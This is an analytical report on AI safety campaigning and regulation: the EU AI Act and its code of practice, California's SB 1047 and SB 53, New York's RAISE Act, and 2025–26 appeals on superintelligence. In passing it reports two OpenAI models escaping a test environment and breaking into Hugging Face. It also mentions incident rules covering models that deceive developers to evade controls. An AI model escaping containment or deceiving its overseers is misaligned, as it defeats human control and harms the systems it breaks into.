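In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with researchers. The group later put industry's share for the whole year at 78%. Members of the Parliament held about two-thirds of their meetings on AI with industry and about a tenth with civil society. Even these figures overstate the safety groups' share, because "civil society" also includes organisations with different concerns.

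FLI was influential for its size, partly because it started early on a subject few people in Brussels understood. Kai Zenner, who advised the conservative MEP Axel Voss on the Act, told Politico that FLI's staff were pragmatic and had legal and technical expertise, though sometimes too worried about technology.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms and relies on a code of practice for the details. Developers can show that they comply by signing and using the code, or by other means. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

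Civil society groups could comment on each draft of the code, but developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Meta told officials that the second draft was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. In March 2025 lawmakers who had negotiated the Act warned that the latest draft would make it voluntary to assess some risks to rights and democracy.

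The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones to examine in depth. The code therefore fits the safety groups' priorities better than the rights groups'. Signatories must also use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. FLI had wanted the law itself to require outside assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

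### Enforcement and delay

The duties on new models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

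In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office used its new powers on 24 August to send developers its first formal requests for information.

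*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which FLI publishes, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents (Uuk, 2026). It also describes a letter in which the think tank The Future Society and two other groups urged EU leaders to use every power in the Act if necessary, including fines and removal from the market. The letter also urged them to build the capacity to check what developers report about their own models.

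The EU has postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Talks on the delay had broken down in the spring because centre-right MEPs, with German support, wanted to let machinery and medical devices follow their own sectoral laws, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The omnibus did not change the date when enforcement of the general-purpose model rules starts.

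### Did safety groups distort the law?

Critics argue that warnings about catastrophe have diverted the AI Act, a law about product safety and rights, from its purpose. In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory said, as critics of the pause letter had, that talk of existential risk was a distraction, and added that it gave companies access to politicians. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objected that narratives about long-term risk avoid legitimate democratic questions about AI and its trade-offs.

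The complaint now extends to the officials who enforce the Act. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many staff in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The scientific panel that advises the office has similar links. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. FLI gave The Future Society €365,000 in one year, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*.

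Rights advocates also wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI models. In April 2023, about two weeks after rejecting FLI's pause letter, Timnit Gebru joined researchers at the AI Now Institute and elsewhere in urging the EU not to exempt them. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk, and CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank critical of longtermism, welcomed the lack of any reference to human extinction. But an explanatory passage in the Act lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among the possible dangers.

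The critics are therefore more convincing about the code and its enforcement than about the Act. The code gives catastrophic risks a fixed place that discrimination lacks, and the rules that most directly address discrimination in hiring or welfare will not apply until December 2027. But the safety groups did not cause that delay, and loss of control is hard to dismiss as a distraction after the Hugging Face break-in.

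### How much the campaigners can claim

FLI plausibly helped bring general-purpose models into the Act. It proposed detailed duties in spring 2022, and by the end of that year the Council had moved from exempting developers of these models to covering them. But FLI's May 2022 paper relied heavily on arguments from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, and parliamentary committees were already proposing their own amendments. ChatGPT would probably have forced negotiators to address general-purpose models in 2023 anyway. The early campaign most likely meant that negotiators already had draft rules to work from.

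Shared wording is weaker evidence of FLI's influence on the Act than it looks. FLI's 2022 definition of a general-purpose system closely resembles the Council's, but both took their list of examples from the Slovenian draft. In 2023 FLI asked negotiators to add harm to "society as a whole" to the Act's definition of significant risk, and the same phrase appears in the final definition of systemic risk. But FLI cited the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the model for this change, and officials could have borrowed from that law without FLI's help.

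FLI had less influence on the special tier for the most powerful models, since it had asked for strict duties on all general-purpose systems. The Future Society may have had more, as it had studied a tiered approach and estimated that about ten developers would fall into the top group. Less than six weeks before the deal, President Biden's executive order had also set a threshold based on computing power.

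FLI did not secure either outside assessment before release or checks on customers, the two duties that would have constrained developers most. Microsoft had more success with its request to drop independent experts, since the Act lets developers test their own models.

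## State AI safety bills in California and New York

Advocacy groups helped to write California's SB 1047, whereas in Brussels they tried to change a law that officials had drafted. The California legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, and New York adopted its own law, the RAISE Act, that December.

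### The sponsors of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three outside organisations as sponsors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), quotes all three at length, each making a different case for the bill.

CAIS, whose political arm was one of the sponsors, now used its 2023 statement on extinction to argue for a specific bill. Encode stressed that the bill promoted practices leading companies already followed and would not burden start-ups. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, was more concerned about competition. It pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and wanted rules to stop them offering better prices to favoured customers.

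This range of arguments probably helped attract groups that did not share CAIS's fears. The supporters included FLI, which funds Encode, but also AI start-ups and an ironworkers' union.

The groups did not get everything they wanted. The bill no longer contained the rules on prices when it reached Newsom. FLI had advised Wiener to limit private donations to CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, because AI companies could use them to gain influence. SB 53, which revived the plan for CalCompute, lets the University of California accept private donations for it.

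### What the bill required

The April version of the bill would have required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify their answer under penalty of perjury. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed their reports. Legislators later removed the certificate, the perjury penalty and the division.

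The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, and to expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to:

- secure the model against theft, prepare a way to shut it down and publish a safety plan before training it;
- test before release whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a weapons attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage;
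- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. California law already made people liable for injuries they caused by failing to take ordinary care. The bill would have added a duty to take specific precautions before anyone was hurt.

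Wiener announced the last major amendments in August. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*, many of them responded to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, and some experts complained that they undermined the bill. But the bill had also become stricter on audits since April. The earlier version told developers to conduct them "as appropriate", while the final one required independent audits every year.

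### Supporters and opponents

"We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. LAist reported that he presented the bill as a way to make companies carry out the safety tests they had already promised President Biden and foreign governments. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and Elon Musk unexpectedly did too. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. After the August amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

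OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government, according to Fortune (2024). Its opposition counts against the suspicion that Sam Altman and other executives had called for regulation in 2023 to shut out smaller rivals, but it also shows that signing the extinction statement had committed them to little. Several prominent Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

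CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the original requirements confusing and infeasible. Developers had no accepted method for showing what a model could not do, and federal officials were still writing guidance. The final bill instead required "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard. But courts usually judge reasonable care by comparing a company's conduct with established practice, and frontier developers had little established practice. A company might therefore have learned only after a disaster that its precautions were inadequate.

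A coalition of trade associations argued that separate Californian standards would add confusion and cost without making anyone much safer, because Biden's executive order already required developers to share test results with the federal government. This argument became much weaker in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by technology companies, argued that the bill would protect the largest developers. It thought the rules favoured versions of existing models over entirely new ones, so fewer newcomers would build their own. Wiener replied that only a handful of companies were training models expensive enough for the bill to cover.

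Open-source developers objected more specifically to being responsible for other people's copies of their models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and alter the model. The bill made some allowance for this. A company needed to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and anyone who modified a model on a large enough scale became responsible for the new version. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's copies did not cause critical harm, and had to account in its tests for the possibility that someone would remove the safeguards.

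Developers cannot supervise strangers' computers, so their lawyers might well have advised them to keep their models' weights private. University researchers and start-ups that relied on free models would then have had to rent access from a few large companies, which could monitor their use, raise prices or cut them off. Yann LeCun of Meta, which published its models' weights, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

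Supporters reasonably answered that nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should find out before publishing a model whether someone could cheaply modify it to help with a mass killing. How much open-source development the bill would have prevented depended on how close open models were to being that dangerous. In 2024 nobody had shown that any were, so the bill would have placed a definite legal burden on open-source developers to protect against an uncertain danger.

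Both sides also cited polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three in California, and each found more support than opposition. In CalChamber's poll, 46% of respondents opposed the bill and 28% supported it after being told that start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars. This was misleading because the bill covered only very expensive models. Most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, so their answers depended heavily on how pollsters described it.

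### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

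Like the first draft of the EU's AI Act, Newsom's objection about settings does not account for general-purpose models. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even if nearly all its users are writing emails. The objection about size is a reason for a broader law, but Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His stated reasons therefore do not fully explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. Concern for the industry probably also mattered, since he began his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

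### From the expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of experts would help the state develop workable rules. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, one of them was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used SB 53 to put its recommendations into law. Rejecting them would have been awkward for Newsom because he had requested the group's advice.

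Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the new bill, SB 53, but the Secure AI Project replaced CAIS's political arm as a sponsor. The September 2025 analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Anthropic among the supporters. The Chamber of Progress remained opposed, while CalChamber and two other trade groups said they would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill.

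SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but sets no standard for the precautions themselves. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. But the risk of a penalty may lead a cautious legal department to promise less. The law also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

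Before the final votes, legislators narrowed the bill to meet industry objections. They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

A less conspicuous change from SB 1047 limited which incidents companies must report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, with no reported injuries. Unless the harm was catastrophic, SB 53 would have required a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's reporting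 rule would have covered any model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### The RAISE Act

In New York, a bill's sponsors are the legislators who introduce it, so official documents show less about the role of outside groups. Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in the Senate in March 2025, and Alex Bores led it in the Assembly. The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953* (2025), borrowed heavily from SB 1047. It had the same thresholds for computing and cost, a nearly identical list of safety incidents, and annual independent audits.

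The New York legislature dropped the audits and the whistleblower protection before passing the bill in June. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B* (2025), still banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations.

The technology industry then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who proposed to scale the bill back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed the original in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*). In March 2026 she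 signed the amendment, which replaced nearly all of the bill's text with text modelled on SB 53.

The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, goes further than California's law in a few respects. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, identify their owners and pay the office's costs. The office can also require more reporting through its own rules, without another bill.

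The table compares SB 1047 as it reached Newsom with the two laws in their final form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
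| What they must publish | Safety plan and audit report, with redactions | Safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | As in SB 53, but the framework must go into detail |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Main penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
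| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Dropped along the way | Safety certificate before training, perjury penalty, Frontier Model Division | Audits, $10 million penalty, cover for contractors | Audits, whistleblower protection, ban on risky releases, $10 million and $30 million penalties |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train from scratch, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving such a model would have exceeded $10 million. Under SB 53, a single penalty is always less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

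### The laws in 2026

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, large developers have had to publish their frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Anyone can check whether a company has published its framework and reports and compare its conduct with its promises, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

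Much of the other evidence, including incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' complaints, is exempt from California's public records law. State agencies will begin publishing annual summaries of incidents and complaints in January 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. The public may learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies reported them or whether the state responded well.

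Both states have passed binding laws, but it is too early to judge how well they will enforce them. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, and the first annual report from the state's new office is not due until 2028. Federal attempts to override state AI laws could also stop both states from enforcing theirs.

### Why the later laws passed

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue, with good evidence, that its defeat prepared the way for the later laws. The veto led directly to the expert group, whose report the same senator and two of the same sponsors then turned into SB 53. New York's legislators started from SB 1047's wording. The shared wording is strong evidence of influence here, because the sequence of drafts shows where it came from.

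A less flattering explanation is that the later laws passed because they required little of developers. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The final versions of the two laws no longer included the provisions that would have let outsiders inspect a company's compliance or made it illegal to release a dangerous model.

But both legislatures had been willing to do more. California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and New York's legislature also voted to ban unreasonably risky releases. Governors Newsom and Hochul refused to accept such a ban. The laws' modest demands therefore better explain why the governors signed them than why legislators took up the subject. The campaign behind SB 1047 deserves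 much of the credit for the legislators' interest.

It is less clear whether SB 1047, the stricter bill, made SB 53 easier to pass. CalChamber's move from outright to conditional opposition is consistent with this, since a disclosure law may look moderate beside one that restricts releases. But the chamber may have objected less to SB 53 just because it required less. California did not try a modest bill first, so there is no way to tell whether one would have passed in 2024 without SB 1047.

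## Public statements of 2025 and 2026 on superintelligence

SB 53 lets developers build what they like if they publish their safety plans and follow them. A week before Newsom signed it, campaigners at the UN asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do. A month later FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the autumn of 2026 about 20 governments, the French president and the UN secretary-general called for testing, shared information and stronger oversight, but none of their appeals included such a prohibition.

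### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2023 pause letter asked companies to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. That pause could have ended on schedule even if nobody had learned to control the technology. In 2025, campaigners addressed governments instead, and FLI made the demand stricter by replacing the end date with conditions. The new demand was also easier for many people to sign because it targeted superintelligence. The earlier pause would have stopped many useful models, whereas someone who wants AI to design medicines can still oppose superintelligence.

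| | Red Lines call | Superintelligence Statement | Pro-Human Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 22 September 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 4 March 2026 |
| Organisers | French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | FLI | FLI and a coalition it convened |
| Demand | An international agreement on what AI must never do | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | 33 principles, including the same prohibition |
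| Time limit | Agreement by the end of 2026 | None, but two conditions for lifting the ban | As in the Statement |
| Signatures on its website | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | 71,390 | 908 people and 313 organisations |

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Some of its examples prohibit uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others apply to the systems themselves, and prohibit deploying a system that helps to make weapons of mass destruction or developing one that can copy or greatly improve itself without human permission.

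These are only examples, because the organisers left the actual list of red lines to scientists and diplomats. That made the call acceptable to people with very different interests. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Anthropic's head of information security; the Chinese AI developer Z.ai; and Scott Wiener and Brando Benifei, two of the lawmakers behind the rules in California and Brussels. But signing did not commit them to any specific red line, and a company can support red lines in general while opposing one that would stop its next model.

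The signers wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers themselves hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations by then, or a joint statement by willing ministers that would start them. Even this was ambitious, since governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty.

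In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and spoke to diplomats from more than 20. They report that the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. However, the organisers convened the workshops and had already published a list of examples covering similar ground, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. Their account of support since the launch also includes Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

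### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports going ahead. According to the institute's introduction, the statement was meant to make widely known how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to build superintelligence.

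*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names many of the first signers. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed earlier texts. Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, later rose to more than twice the 31,810 on FLI's page for the pause letter.

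The statement is too vague to serve as a law. FLI did not explain who would measure the scientific consensus, how large a majority it would need, or which country's public would have to agree. FLI also defined superintelligence inconsistently, as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the introduction but only on "most" of them in the press release. The second definition would bring the ban into force earlier.

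Signers also disagreed about how drastic the demand was. Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, likewise presented it as temporary. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", and its conditions could keep the prohibition in place for decades. Russell's description is right only if developers have a realistic way of meeting those conditions, and there is still no agreement on what evidence would show that a system much cleverer than its makers is safe.

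FLI published a poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of Americans thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on its safety. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached that figure by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, which counts people who were undecided or wanted only light regulation as opponents of the race.

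### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reproduces part of a news report, the guests did not know who else would be there until they entered the room. They ratified a text that the coalition had drafted at several workshops, and FLI published it in March.

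The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. One repeats the prohibition on superintelligence and both its conditions. Most of the others deal with more familiar complaints. The signers want companies to label AI-generated content and stop chatbots from exploiting children's emotions. They also oppose legal personhood for AI and government bailouts for AI companies, and they want criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

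Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists supporters that had not usually campaigned alongside AI safety groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode also endorsed it.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes its signatories as agreeing with "the spirit" of its principles, so they did not have to accept every part of it. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, used the same phrase in its own statement, then asked for eight policies on matters such as collective bargaining, copyright and training, without mentioning superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also signed. A few months earlier, he had set up a team to build what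 he calls "humanist superintelligence".

The number of endorsing organisations is also inflated. The list on the declaration's website, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), names several groups twice, and one entry reads only "Self". The large unions and churches matter much more than the total, because they have members who vote and staff who already know legislators. Their support is good evidence of a wide alliance on children, jobs and corporate liability, but weaker evidence that teachers or evangelicals want an international ban on superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group that supports AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

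FLI took account of this in its advertising. In February 2026 it started a campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where legislators were considering AI bills. It planned to spend up to $8 million, more than its marketing and communications budget for 2025. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million. In the passage from the advertisements quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, FLI praises the hands that "built America" and points out that a machine cannot teach a son right from wrong, but does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

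Ekō ran a public petition for the declaration but directed its criticism at a different target. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō accuses billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman of treating the world as a laboratory. Ekō hoped to make the petition the largest public campaign on AI in history and promised that the organisers would deliver the result to policymakers and executives. Attacking billionaires may attract people on the left, but it fits awkwardly with a declaration signed by Richard Branson, who is also a billionaire.

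### Briefings and street protests

ControlAI's one-to-one briefings of British politicians have taken roughly a week and a half of staff time for each of its 125 signatures. A legislator's signature matters more than one from a member of the public, since legislators can ask questions, propose amendments and vote on legislation.

ControlAI's statement is milder than FLI's. It warns about superintelligence but calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems rather than a prohibition, so its 125 signatures do not show support for a prohibition. The Labour Party promised such regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, and Labour MPs could therefore sign without opposing their own party's programme. This helps explain the campaign's speed.

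Street protests have drawn few people. Several dozen joined PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to declare that his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other AI companies did too. The strikes attracted reporters, but neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

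Small protests can help a movement because they give committed supporters something to do and can make its other demands look moderate. But they are poor evidence of public demand, and a politician who sees 60 protesters may conclude that most voters do not care. PauseAI's American branch has also held 194 meetings with lawmakers.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with 20 other signatories. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The original list did not include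 the United States, China, France or Britain, and so lacked the government that ControlAI had worked hardest to influence.

The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

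*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report in The Jakarta Post, described these as binding safety measures. The word "mandatory" supports that description, but the appeal is not binding, and the leaders addressed this request to companies without promising to pass laws making testing mandatory. When an interviewer asked what such an appeal changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, conceded that the question was fair and answered that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026).

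Støre's remarks five days before the appeal was published are unusually direct evidence of what prompted it. He said he was in close contact with colleagues abroad because the heads of three large American AI companies were warning about their own work. He added that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) identifies the executives as Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Støre did not credit any campaign group. In the appeal, he and the other leaders cited warnings from scientists and executives, and recent cases of AI systems breaking into real computer networks.

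*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global body for "technology stability".

The campaigners may have had some indirect influence. Representatives of the EU and seven countries had attended the Red Lines workshops, and four of those eight (the EU, Canada, Denmark and Singapore) signed the appeal. The institution it proposes also resembles the verification body that the Red Lines organisers wanted. But companies had used capability thresholds in their safety plans for years, and proposals for an international AI agency go back at least to 2023. Without a drafting history, Støre's explanation is better evidence than the resemblance.

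The leaders did not adopt the campaigners' main demand either. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or slow AI development, and that he thought cooperation was best. Støre came closer to the campaigners' position, saying the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control.

Two days after the appeal, the heads of major AI companies asked the UN for regulation. Amodei told the meeting that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). FLI welcomed the week's events but called for further action. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asked for practical solutions to match the urgency. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the proposals "excellent first steps" but insisted that governments must not protect companies from liability in return.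 He also wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had made it safe.

Brakel claimed that heads of state were recognising for the first time that companies could not manage the risks alone, but that overlooks the EU's AI Act and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley in 2023. The September appeal was new mainly because national leaders, instead of officials or ministers, proposed a permanent institution with a role in verification.

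### Paris and the UN in November

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

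Unlike the September leaders, these companies made promises about their own conduct, so outsiders can at least criticise them for breaking one. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets the companies decide when outside testing applies. The organisers of the Red Lines call had good access in Paris, where they held a conference under the label of France's G7 presidency. However, the Paris Call contains no red lines, and its two main promises are closer to the September appeal than to any campaign text.

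On 23 November António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A secretary-general can raise a subject with governments but cannot make them act, and they had already missed his deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

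Like the Red Lines call, Guterres's new request combines a deadline with independent oversight. It is hard to attribute to that campaign, because he had already supported the idea of an international AI agency in June 2023. The request also shows how little the campaign's deadline had achieved, since the head of the UN was asking governments to start work on an agreement five weeks before they were supposed to have one in operation.

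### Objections to a prohibition

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls FLI's proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. One reason to think it futile is that nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists. A ban would have to restrict something inspectors can observe, most likely the computing power used to train a model. Governments could register advanced chips, monitor the data centres that hold them and forbid training above a set amount of computation. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so that limit would have to fall over time. Inspectors would also need to distinguish forbidden training from answering users' questions, which often happens on the same chips.

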